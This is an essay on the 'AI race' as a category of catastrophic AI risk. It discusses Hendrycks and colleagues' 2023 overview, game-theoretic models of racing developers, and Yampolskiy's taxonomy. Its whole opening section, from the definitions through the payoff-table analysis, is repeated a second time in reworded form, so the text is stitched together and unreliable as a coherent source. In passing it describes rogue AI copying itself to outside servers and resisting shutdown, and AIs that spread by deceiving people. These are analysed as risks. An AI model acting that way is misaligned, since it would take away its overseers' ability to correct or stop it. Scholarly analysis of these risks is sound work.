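# The AI race as its own category of catastrophic risk

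## What a race is, and how it can leave every competitor worse off

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states develop or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) faster, or give it more control, than they would if their rivals held back. Some overviews of catastrophic AI risks list the race as a separate cause, alongside malicious people, accidents and systems that escape control. The best-known list of this kind appears in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) keeps the same four headings. Whether the race belongs on such a list depends a good deal on what the words mean.

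### Harms and their causes

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, or the lasting loss of human control over society. An engineered pandemic that killed five million people would count. Writers set the bar in different places: Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start at 100 million deaths, or something comparably bad. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every cognitive domain.)

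A pathway is a chain of events that ends in a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues give a fictional example in which a biotechnology company shares a bioengineering model with approved researchers and the model leaks. An extremist group that had tried for years to engineer a virus succeeds with the model's help, and millions die. The group meant to kill, so this is misuse, which is harm that people intentionally cause with AI.

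Misalignment does not require such intent. A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. OpenAI researchers once tried to train a system to write helpful, uplifting text, but accidentally flipped the sign of its reward during a code cleanup. Overnight, the result was a system that produced hate-filled and sexually explicit text. A rogue AI is a misaligned system that people can no longer control. It might copy itself to servers its developer does not own and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down.

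Organizational risk is the risk of accidents caused by how a developer or user of AI is run. A clear example from outside AI is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in January 1986 despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws. Everyone on board died. A single event can fall into several of these categories. The OpenAI system was misaligned, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe the incident as an organizational accident because it began with a coding mistake and nobody stopped the run.

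Suppose someone drops a lit match in a forest after a month without rain. The match is a risk source, a cause that can start a pathway of its own. The dry weather is a risk factor (some writers say "amplifier"), a condition that makes other pathways more likely or more severe. A risk factor can still be important. Dry weather doesn't start fires, but it makes matches, campfires and sparks from passing trains all more dangerous, and over a bad summer it may account for more burnt forest than any one of them.

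Causes also differ in how close they are to the harm. In the 1960s, Ford was losing ground to imported cars and planned to design and build a new model in only 25 months. The Pinto reached customers ahead of schedule, with a fuel tank near the rear bumper that could explode in a rear collision. The tank was the proximate, or nearest, cause of the deadly fires, and foreign competition was a more distant one. Hendrycks and colleagues also trace the two Boeing crashes that killed 346 people from a poorly tested flight-control system back to the company's rivalry with Airbus.

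A distant cause is different from a risk factor. A landlord who pays an arsonist is a distant cause of the fire, but he still started it. The dry grass around the house is only a risk factor, even though it is right next to the flames. Competition is far back in the chain of causes in the Ford and Boeing cases, but that alone doesn't settle whether it started the harm or was only a risk factor.

### What competitors race to do

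A company or state is racing if it develops AI faster than it would if its rivals held back. A company that would move just as fast without rivals is not racing, however reckless it may be. Nobody can observe what a company or state would have done if its rivals had held back, so claims that it is racing usually rest on what its leaders say and on what it does right after a competitor moves.

The word "race" covers three distinct activities. The first is building more capable AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The second is deploying AI. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today"; within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. The third is handing AI decisions that people used to make,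 as when a company automates a whole department because a rival's costs have fallen, or an army lets software order a counterattack because it fears that human officers would react too slowly.

Competitors can build AI faster, deploy it faster, or hand more decisions over to it. Each can happen without the others, and each carries a different danger. A company can train a powerful model and never release it, and a defence ministry can delegate decisions to software it bought from someone else. Faster building leaves less time to learn how to control each generation of systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with systems at any given level before better ones replace them. Faster deployment exposes the public to poorly tested products. Handing over decisions removes the people who might have caught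 a mistake, and this can happen even when the AI works exactly as its makers intended.

People disagree about whether a race is under way partly because they have different activities in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say an actor is "racing to AGI" only if its choices about the most advanced AI are aimed mainly at reaching AGI before anyone else. They think a race needs a finishing line (there is no race for gross domestic product), and by this strict definition they did not think in 2025 that an AGI race had begun. Microsoft in 2023 would still count as racing to deploy AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe an American narrative that the race with China has already begun, but they judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

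### Companies and states

In the corporate race, companies compete for customers, revenue and investment. Governments can, at least in principle, impose the same rule on all of them at once.

In the military race, states compete for security and for advantage in war. The largest proposed prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether AGI would confer one is disputed. No authority stands above states, so treaties restrain them only as far as the parties can check on one another and penalize violations.

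The race between companies and the race between states overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study based on games in which players act out AI competition, describes races between companies alone, between state-backed companies, and between states themselves. State backing weakens the one clear advantage of the corporate race, which is that a government can set and enforce rules for the competitors. A government that sees its companies as competing on the nation's behalf has a reason not to regulate them. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

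### A game between two developers

A simple game gives the standard explanation of why competitors who can see the danger race anyway. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful, which means testing thoroughly before each step, or fast, which means skipping some of the tests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs below to set out the case for racing, which they reject. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

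| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by going fast too. Going fast gets A more in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

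Neither developer is malicious or confused about the game, and each might prefer that both be careful. But a developer that switches to careful on its own drops from 2 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch first. The outcome where neither is careful is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

The game is called the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, and Albert Tucker later added the story of the two prisoners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The two often cooperated, even though the payoffs in the table mean that each player does better in a single round by not cooperating.

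The table assumes that each developer chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, and that they have no way to enforce an agreement. They may promise each other to be careful, but if A believes B's promise, A does better by breaking its own.

### What repetition and rules change

Developers can sustain cooperation if the game is repeated. Suppose another round follows the current one with probability *d*, and each developer stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast forever (a strategy called a grim trigger). If both stay careful, each can expect a total payoff of 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*). A developer that goes fast in the first round gets 4, then 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Staying careful is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. Developers who expect to keep meeting can therefore keep each other careful,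 provided each can see what the other is doing.

The threat of punishment can fail for two reasons. First, if both competitors know which round is the last, neither can be punished later for going fast in it, so the threat also disappears from the round before, and so on back to the start. Second, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the arrival of AGI would end the game, leaving the loser no later round in which to punish anyone. In their model, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when careful work yields large benefits in the meantime. With the numbers in the table, the grim trigger stops working once the chance that the current round is the last exceeds one half.

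Unlike the two developers in the table, real players also don't start every round level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. It found that falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. An idealised game is weak evidence about how companies or governments behave, but the result suggests that a competitor's position in the race matters as well as the payoffs.

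A binding rule changes the payoffs directly. Suppose a regulator fines any developer that goes fast. A fine above 1 pushes the reward for outrunning a careful rival below 3, so two careful developers no longer have a reason to cheat. A fine above 2 makes careful the better choice whatever the rival does. This works even if the developers are as greedy as before. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same case for regulation, arguing that companies are more willing to develop safety measures if their competitors must meet the same standard. States have no regulator to fine them, so they have to use inspections and threats instead.

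### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

The most contested number in the table is the 4, which represents the belief that a developer does best when it goes fast and its rival is careful.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is much more dangerous than its advocates admit, and they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. This makes a race worse for both developers, but each still does better by racing if the other races, since 1 beats 0. The incentives change if the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to below 3, the payoff when both are careful. That could happen if a developer that rushes ahead alone runs a serious risk of building something that destroys everyone, itself included. Careful then becomes the best reply to careful, while fast remains the best reply to fast. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma, and others call it a stag hunt. It has two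 stable outcomes, one good and one bad, and the players must convince each other that they will both choose the good one.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates how likely doom must be for building superintelligence alone to be worse than mutual restraint. Let the value of a world in which nobody builds superintelligence be zero, *W* the gain from winning, and *D* the loss if the winner's AI is misaligned and brings doom. Building alone is worse whenever the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent.

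This corrects the common claim that racing is inevitable, but I would not rely on the exact figure because it depends on measuring human extinction and victory on the same scale.

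## What a race is, and how it can leave every competitor worse off

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states develop or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) faster, or give it more control, than they would if their rivals held back. Some overviews of catastrophic AI risks list the race as a separate cause of catastrophe, alongside malicious people, accidents and systems that escape control. The best-known such list is in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), and the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) keeps the same four headings. Whether the race belongs on such a list depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

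### Harms and their causes

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, or the lasting loss of human control over society. An engineered pandemic that killed five million people would count. Writers set the bar in different places: Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start at 100 million deaths, or something comparably bad. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every cognitive domain.)

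A pathway is a chain of events that ends in a catastrophe. In a fictional example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a biotechnology company shares a bioengineering model with approved researchers, the model leaks, an extremist group uses it to engineer a virus after years of failed attempts, and millions die. Because the group meant to kill, this is an example of misuse, which is harm that people intentionally cause by using AI.

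A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. For example, researchers at OpenAI tried to train a system to write helpful, uplifting text, but accidentally flipped the sign of its reward during a code cleanup. The resulting system produced hate-filled and sexually explicit text overnight. A rogue AI is a misaligned system that people can no longer control. It might copy itself to servers its developer does not own and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down.

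Organizational risk is the risk of accidents caused by how an organization that develops or uses AI is run. In a clear example from outside AI, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws, and everyone on board died. A single event can fall into several of these categories. The OpenAI system was misaligned, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe the incident as an organizational accident because a coding error started it and nobody stopped the run.

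Suppose someone drops a lit match in a forest after a month without rain. The match is a risk source, a cause that can start a pathway of its own. The dry weather is a risk factor (some writers say "amplifier"), a condition that makes other pathways more likely or more severe. Dry weather doesn't start fires, but it makes matches, campfires and sparks from passing trains more dangerous all at once. A risk factor isn't necessarily minor, since over a bad summer dry weather may account for more burnt forest than any one of these sources.

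Causes also differ in how directly they lead to harm. As imported cars gained market share in the 1960s, Ford planned to design and build a new model, the Pinto, in only 25 months. It reached customers ahead of schedule, with a fuel tank near the rear bumper that could explode in a rear collision. The tank was the proximate, or most direct, cause of the deadly fires, and foreign competition was a more distant one. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly trace the two Boeing crashes that killed 346 people to a poorly tested flight-control system, and trace that system to the company's rivalry with Airbus.

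Distant causes and risk factors are different things. A landlord who pays an arsonist is a distant cause of the fire, but he still started it. Dry grass around the house is only a risk factor, even though it is right next to the flames. In the Ford and Boeing cases, competition comes early in the chain of causes, but that alone doesn't settle whether it started the harm, as the landlord did, or only made it more likely, as the grass did.

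### What competitors race to do

A company or state is in an AI race if it moves faster than it would if its rivals held back. Even a reckless company is not racing if it would move just as fast without rivals. Nobody can observe what would have happened if rivals had held back, so claims that a company or state is racing usually rest on what its leaders say and what it does right after a competitor moves.

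The word "race" covers three different activities. The first is building more capable AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the government create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The second is putting AI into use. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, chief executive Satya Nadella said that "a race starts today"; within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. The third is letting AI make decisions that people used to make, as when a company automates a whole department because a rival's costs have fallen, or an army lets software order a counterattack because it fears that human officers would react too slowly.

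Building AI faster, deploying it faster and handing decisions over to it can happen separately. A company can train a powerful model and never release it, and a defence ministry can delegate decisions to software that it bought from someone else. The dangers also differ. Faster building leaves less time to learn how to control each generation of systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development runs twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with systems at any given level before better ones replace them. Faster deployment exposes the public to poorly tested products. Handing over decisions removes the people who might have caught a mistake, even when the AI works exactly as its makers intended.

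People disagree about whether a race is under way partly because they have different activities in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say an actor is "racing to AGI" only if its choices about the most advanced AI serve mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. They think a race needs a finishing line, so there is no race for gross domestic product. In 2025, they did not think an AGI race in this strict sense had begun. Microsoft in 2023 would still count as racing to deploy. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe an American narrative that the race with China has already begun, but they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

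### Companies and states

Companies in the corporate race compete for customers, revenue and investment. Governments can, at least in principle, impose the same rule on all of them at once.

In the military race, states compete for security and for advantage in war. The largest proposed prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether AGI would confer one is disputed. No authority stands above states, so a treaty restrains them only as far as the parties can check on one another and penalize violations.

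Races between companies and races between states overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study based on games that simulate AI competition, describes races between companies alone, races between state-backed companies, and races directly between states. The one clear advantage of a race between companies is that a government can act as referee. State backing weakens that advantage, because a government that sees its companies as competing for the nation has a reason to leave them alone. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

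### A game between two developers

A simple game gives the standard explanation of why competitors who can see the danger would race anyway. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful, testing thoroughly before each step, or fast, skipping some of the tests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the payoffs below to set out the case for racing, which they reject. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

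| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by going fast. Going fast gives A a better result in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. B faces the same choice and reasons the same way. Both go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

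Neither developer is malicious or confused, and each might prefer that both be careful. But if one switches to careful on its own, its payoff drops from 2 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch first. Neither being careful is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

The game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. Albert Tucker later added the story of the two prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts that Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in a row. The two often cooperated, though rational players would not cooperate in a single round.

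The table assumes that the developers play once, that each chooses without knowing what the other will do, and that neither can enforce an agreement. They may promise each other to be careful, but if A believes B's promise, A does better by breaking its own.

### What repetition and rules change

Developers can sustain cooperation if they face the same choice repeatedly. Let *d* be the probability that another round follows the current one, and suppose each developer stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast forever (game theorists call this a grim trigger). If both stay careful, each can expect a total of 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). A developer that goes fast in the first round gets 4 and then 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Staying careful is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. Developers who expect to keep meeting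 can therefore keep each other careful, if each can see what the other is doing.

The threat of punishment stops working if both competitors know which round is the last. Neither can be punished for going fast in that round, so both will. Since both will go fast in the last round anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. AI may also end the game abruptly, at a time nobody can predict. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats the arrival of AGI as a one-time event that ends the game, which leaves the loser no later round in which to punish anyone. In this model, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when careful work brings large benefits in the meantime. With the numbers in the table, the grim trigger stops working once the chance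 that the current round is the last exceeds one half.

Unlike the two developers in the table, real competitors also seldom stay level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe choice. An idealised game is weak evidence about how companies or governments behave, but it suggests that a competitor's position in the race matters as well as the payoffs.

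A binding rule changes the payoffs directly. Suppose a regulator fines any developer that goes fast. A fine above 1 pushes the reward for outrunning a careful rival below 3, so two careful developers no longer have a reason to cheat. A fine above 2 makes careful the better choice whatever the rival does, even if the developers are as greedy as before. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue for regulation on the grounds that companies are more willing to develop safety measures if their competitors must meet the same standard. States have no regulator to fine them, so they have to rely on inspections and threats instead.

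### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

The most contested number in the table is the 4, which represents the belief that a developer does best by going fast while its rival is careful.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is much more dangerous than its advocates admit, and they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. This makes the outcome worse but doesn't remove the incentive to race, since 1 still beats 0. The incentive changes if the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to below 3, which could happen if a developer that rushes ahead alone runs a serious risk of building something that destroys everyone, itself included. Each developer then does best by matching the other's choice, whether careful or fast. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma, and others call it a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one good and one bad, and the players have to convince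 each other that they will both choose the good one.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates how likely doom must be for building superintelligence alone to be worse than mutual restraint. If a world in which nobody builds superintelligence has a value of zero, winning brings a gain of *W*, and doom from the winner's misaligned AI brings a loss of *D*, then building alone is worse whenever the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent.

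The exact figure deserves little weight because it depends on measuring victory and human extinction on the same scale. But the argument does undercut the common claim that racing is inevitable. Abraham and colleagues derive both games from a single model. Developers face the prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from pulling ahead exceeds the shared risk, and the milder game when it doesn't. Even in the milder game, two developers who already expect each other to go fast will go fast.

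Both games represent the bad outcome only as a number. A payoff of 2 where 3 was possible means that haste made things worse, but doesn't specify how. The harm might come from a misaligned system that nobody had time to test, a model that thieves copied, or a war. Several of those harms already have their own names. Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless count the race among four "risk sources", while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places race dynamics under "risk amplifiers". The two classifications differ on whether a race is itself a source of catastrophe or a condition that worsens the other sources.

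## What the 2023 overview put under the heading AI race

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic AI risks by type of cause. Malicious use has an intentional cause, organizational risks have an accidental one, and rogue AIs have an internal one, the difficulty of controlling a system more intelligent than the people who built it. The AI race has an "environmental/structural" cause, because competitors pressure one another into taking risks that none of them wants.

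The 2023 overview describes the race slightly differently in different places. The introduction mentions only pressure to deploy AI unsafely. The abstract adds pressure to cede control to AI, and the executive summary adds pressure to rush its development. The heading therefore covers building AI, deploying it and handing decisions over to it, though few of the dangers listed under it involve all three.

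### Seven dangers under one heading

The part on the AI race covers military competition, then corporate competition, then an argument about evolution that applies to both. The military section starts with autonomous weapons, which find and kill targets without a human decision. Hendrycks and colleagues think armed forces probably first used them in Libya in March 2020, when a drone hunted down retreating fighters. They worry that such weapons would make wars easier to start, since a leader who sends machines instead of soldiers does not have to answer for soldiers' deaths.

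"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" next discusses cyberwarfare. In 2015 a unit of the Russian military hacked into Ukraine's power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. AI could make such attacks more destructive and harder to trace, and a country that can't tell who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong one. The paper then describes automated warfare, in which armies let AI make command decisions because human officers can't keep up, until a malfunction on one side starts a war that nobody ordered. The last military topic is leaders' willingness to accept some risk of human extinction if the alternative is near-certain defeat. The precedent is the Cold War, when President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

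In the corporate half, companies neglect safety to release products first. A Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Companies also replace staff with AI to keep up with rivals, which leads toward an automated economy. The evolutionary argument is that competition will spread the AIs that are best at gaining influence, including deceptive ones.

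The table follows each item to the point where people die or lose control, and names what the harm passes through on the way.

| Item | How the harm comes about | What it runs through |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Leaders go to war more readily, or the weapons malfunction, escape control or fall into terrorists' hands | War, accident, rogue AI or misuse |
| Cyberwarfare | Attackers wreck power or water systems, and the victim may strike back at the wrong country | Misuse, then possibly war |
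| Automated warfare | A false alarm sets off automatic retaliation on both sides | Accident, then war |
| Accepting a risk of extinction | A military builds AI weapons that escape its control, or its laboratory leaks a pathogen | Rogue AI or accident |
| Safety cut for profit | A company releases a powerful system before anyone knows how to make it safe | Accident or rogue AI |
| Automated economy | People hand over work and decisions until they can no longer run their own society | None of these, though automated AI research could lead to rogue AI |
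| Evolutionary pressure | AIs that deceive people and resist shutdown become widespread | Rogue AI |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. "Rogue AI" seems the better label for the argument about "selfish" AIs, because it ends with AIs that harm people in pursuit of their own goals and prevent anyone from turning them off. But Hendrycks and colleagues call an AI "selfish" if it expands the influence of AIs at people's expense, even if it has no idea what a human is. An AI that only takes over somebody's job would qualify, and that harm is closer to the automated economy than to rogue AI.

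In the entry on autonomous weapons, Hendrycks and his co-authors say explicitly that the existence of these weapons is not necessarily a catastrophe in itself. They call the weapons an "on-ramp" to catastrophes that stem from malicious use, accidents, loss of control or a greater likelihood of war. All of these causes except war have their own headings elsewhere in the overview.

The automated economy is the only item under this heading that could lead to catastrophe without misuse, an accident, a rogue AI or a war. Mass unemployment alone would not count as a catastrophe, but Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "a gradual slide into dependence" in which people lose the skills to run civilization and no longer effectively control it. Automated AI research, which is part of the same item, is an exception to this gradual pace. They suggest that if a company could run 10,000 copies of a world-class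 AI researcher at a hundred times human speed, it might compress decades of progress into a few months, and people might lose the ability to manage the results.

The AI race heading also covers war between states, which fits badly under malicious use, particularly if the war starts with a false alarm. The overview's malicious use category covers terrorists, people who deliberately release dangerous AI agents, propagandists, and governments or companies that use AI to entrench their power. Without the AI race category, neither war nor the slide into dependence would have an obvious place in the list.

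Some of the dangers under this heading do not depend on a race, however. A leader who no longer fears political backlash over dead soldiers may start a war even if no other country is developing autonomous weapons. The overview treats cyberwarfare as a danger because AI makes attacks easier, which is also the reason it gives, in the part on malicious use, for AI making bioterrorism more likely. The greater likelihood of war and of cyberattacks comes from military AI itself, so a state that acquired it without racing would face both dangers too.

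### Why accidents have a heading of their own

Several of the items under the AI race heading involve accidents, which the overview also covers under organizational risk. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the two headings separate because, they argue, terrible accidents happen even when competitive pressure is low.

The overview's main examples are two disasters from 1986. When NASA launched Challenger that January, the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely died down. NASA cared a great deal about keeping up its pace of launches, but no rival was forcing it to. In April, a badly prepared night shift at the state-run Chernobyl nuclear plant mishandled a safety test involving the reactor's cooling system. The reactor exploded and contaminated large parts of Europe. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that the plant faced no international competition.

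These cases support the claim that an organization can fail without a race. If all AI developers stopped competing, one of them could still make a disastrous mistake. The cases don't show that a race can cause a catastrophe when every organization is well run. The industrial examples under the race heading don't show this either, because at Ford and Boeing, competition caused harm through bad safety decisions inside the company.

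Two other accidents in the overview show how little can separate the AI race from organizational risks. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, which had neglected maintenance and staff training as profits fell. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Investigators blamed a procedural failure and poor maintenance. Hendrycks and colleagues file Bhopal under the AI race and Sverdlovsk under organizational risks, though the accidents differ mainly in why maintenance was poor.

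Sverdlovsk is also an awkward example of an accident without competition. Perhaps nobody was rushing the staff, but the Soviet Union was presumably running a military anthrax laboratory because it had enemies. A race can lead a country to build a dangerous facility even when it isn't the reason somebody failed to maintain it.

Competition also appears in the overview's fictional story about weak safety culture. A company's chief risk officer warns that its next model could help hackers break into critical systems. The other executives are unconcerned, and one says competitors have done much less to prevent misuse. The rivals' low standards make the company's own look good, though no rival is threatening to overtake it. Terrorists eventually use a later model to steal nuclear and biological secrets, so in this story a badly run company enables malicious use.

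### A distant cause with the wrong label

Hendrycks and colleagues call the four headings "risk sources" in their introduction and "proximate causes", the ones closest to the harm, in their conclusion. But the race is seldom close to the harm in their discussion of how the four risks connect, shortly before the conclusion.

In one of the overview's examples, a corporate race leads a company to spend less on information security. One of its AI systems leaks, and a malicious person obtains it. In another, a company has weak safety practices, and one of its research teams, under competitive pressure, mistakes general improvements in AI for safety work. Models then improve faster, which leaves less time to learn how to control them, and the company eventually releases one that escapes control. In both examples, the race is an early cause, and a malicious person or a rogue AI does the damage.

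Competition plays a different role in the overview's military example. An arms race makes AI weapons more powerful and more autonomous, so a loss of control would kill more people, even if the race did not cause that loss of control.

"Risk source" is a more accurate term here than "proximate," because a source can come early in a chain of events, as a landlord does when he pays an arsonist. The race is still a source even though it raises other risks, since any of the overview's four categories of risk can make another worse. Hendrycks and colleagues think that severe malicious use could destabilize society and make the other dangers more likely, and that weak organizational safety can intensify a race.

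The harder problem is that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in discussing how its four risks connect, says so little about harm that a race causes without the other three. The closest it comes is a sentence saying that economic automation could erode human control if it accelerated dramatically. Elsewhere it says that competition drives people to "a state of heightened risk", which is how one would describe a risk factor.

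### What Yampolskiy meant by "environment"

Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for their four kinds of cause. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), he sorted the ways an AI system can become dangerous into a grid. Its two rows separate systems that become dangerous before deployment from those that do so after it, and its four columns list the causes: on purpose, by mistake, environment, and independently. The last column is for systems that become dangerous by modifying themselves.

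Yampolskiy used "environment" to mean "miscellaneous cases related to the surroundings of the system". Before deployment, people might obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from extraterrestrials or a search through the space of possible minds. They might also upload an animal's mind, or find that inactive stretches of DNA do something unexpected when run as computer code. After deployment, a manufacturing defect or a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the hardware, which would make the system unfriendly if its friendliness depended on that bit. Yampolskiy thought this was very unlikely but still worth guarding against.

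None of these examples involves companies or states competing with each other. Yampolskiy puts robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons under "on purpose", the column that corresponds to malicious use. Under his scheme, autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare would therefore move out of the race heading. The competition he mentions in his conclusions is between machines and people for work, which he considers a mild danger. He also says that wars between AIs could be extremely dangerous to humanity, but he doesn't give them a column.

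The other columns don't exactly match the overview's categories either. For instance, he lists goals that conflict with human values under "by mistake", while Hendrycks and colleagues discuss flawed goals under rogue AIs. He acknowledges that most of the problems could fit several columns.

The citation doesn't support treating competition as a cause of the same rank as malice, accident and loss of control. Yampolskiy was classifying dangerous systems, whereas a race is a relationship between the people who build and use them. An AI that obediently runs a department for a company afraid of its rivals would barely count as dangerous in his classification. The mismatch doesn't show that races are harmless. Nor does it make "structural" a bad name for what they do, since authors often borrow a scheme and fill it with something new.

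### The most likely cause of what?

Hendrycks and colleagues end the corporate half with their boldest claim about the race. They think that if humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, the most likely reason will be that companies and states failed to cooperate to end these races. They use "existential catastrophe" to mean one from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. They don't quantify the claim.

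Ranking causes in this way requires a rule for assigning each catastrophe to a cause. Suppose the leaked system in the overview's example helps a terrorist kill most of humanity. This counts as a malicious-use catastrophe if we assign it to the nearest cause, but as an AI race catastrophe if we assign it to the earliest of the four causes in the chain. We could also ask what would have prevented it, but that may not identify a single cause, because a slower race, better information security or the terrorist deciding not to attack might each have been enough.

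These rules give very different rankings. Under a nearest-cause rule, most of the items in the table would count toward misuse, accidents, rogue AI or war, leaving the race little besides the automated economy. Under an earliest-cause rule, the race might come first almost automatically, since nearly every leading developer has rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues don't choose between the two rules, but their phrase "proximate causes" would suggest the nearest-cause rule, which is less favourable to their claim.

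A more charitable reading is that ending the races would reduce the total risk more than any other single achievement. That could well be true. It would also be consistent with how the overview describes the alternatives, since it calls the mechanisms behind rogue AI "more speculative" and treats evolution as a "robust" process. But this is a claim about which problem is most worth solving, and it could be correct even if every catastrophe that a race made possible came about through misuse, an accident or a rogue AI.

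### The scheme in the 2024 textbook

Hendrycks reused the scheme almost unchanged in the opening chapter of his textbook. He kept the four "risk sources" and their four kinds of cause, and he still describes autonomous weapons as an "on-ramp". The race still has military, corporate and evolutionary parts, and the chapter ends, as before, with a discussion of how the risks connect. He left out the practical suggestions that closed each part of the overview, and he covers governance later in the book.

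The larger change is that Hendrycks uses the preface to match each category to a later chapter: malicious use to governance, organizational risks to safety engineering, and rogue AIs to the safety of single systems. He matches the race, which he calls "AI arms race dynamics", to a chapter on collective action problems. That chapter covers the prisoner's dilemma, the bargaining failures that lead to war, and natural selection among AIs. This gives the category a firmer basis than the reference to Yampolskiy did, because collective action problems can arise among competitors even when each acts sensibly.

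Hendrycks calls the matching "imperfect" because many of the risks fall into more than one category. For example, the chapter on single systems includes a section on "structural pressures toward power-seeking AI", which puts a structural cause under the heading of rogue AI.

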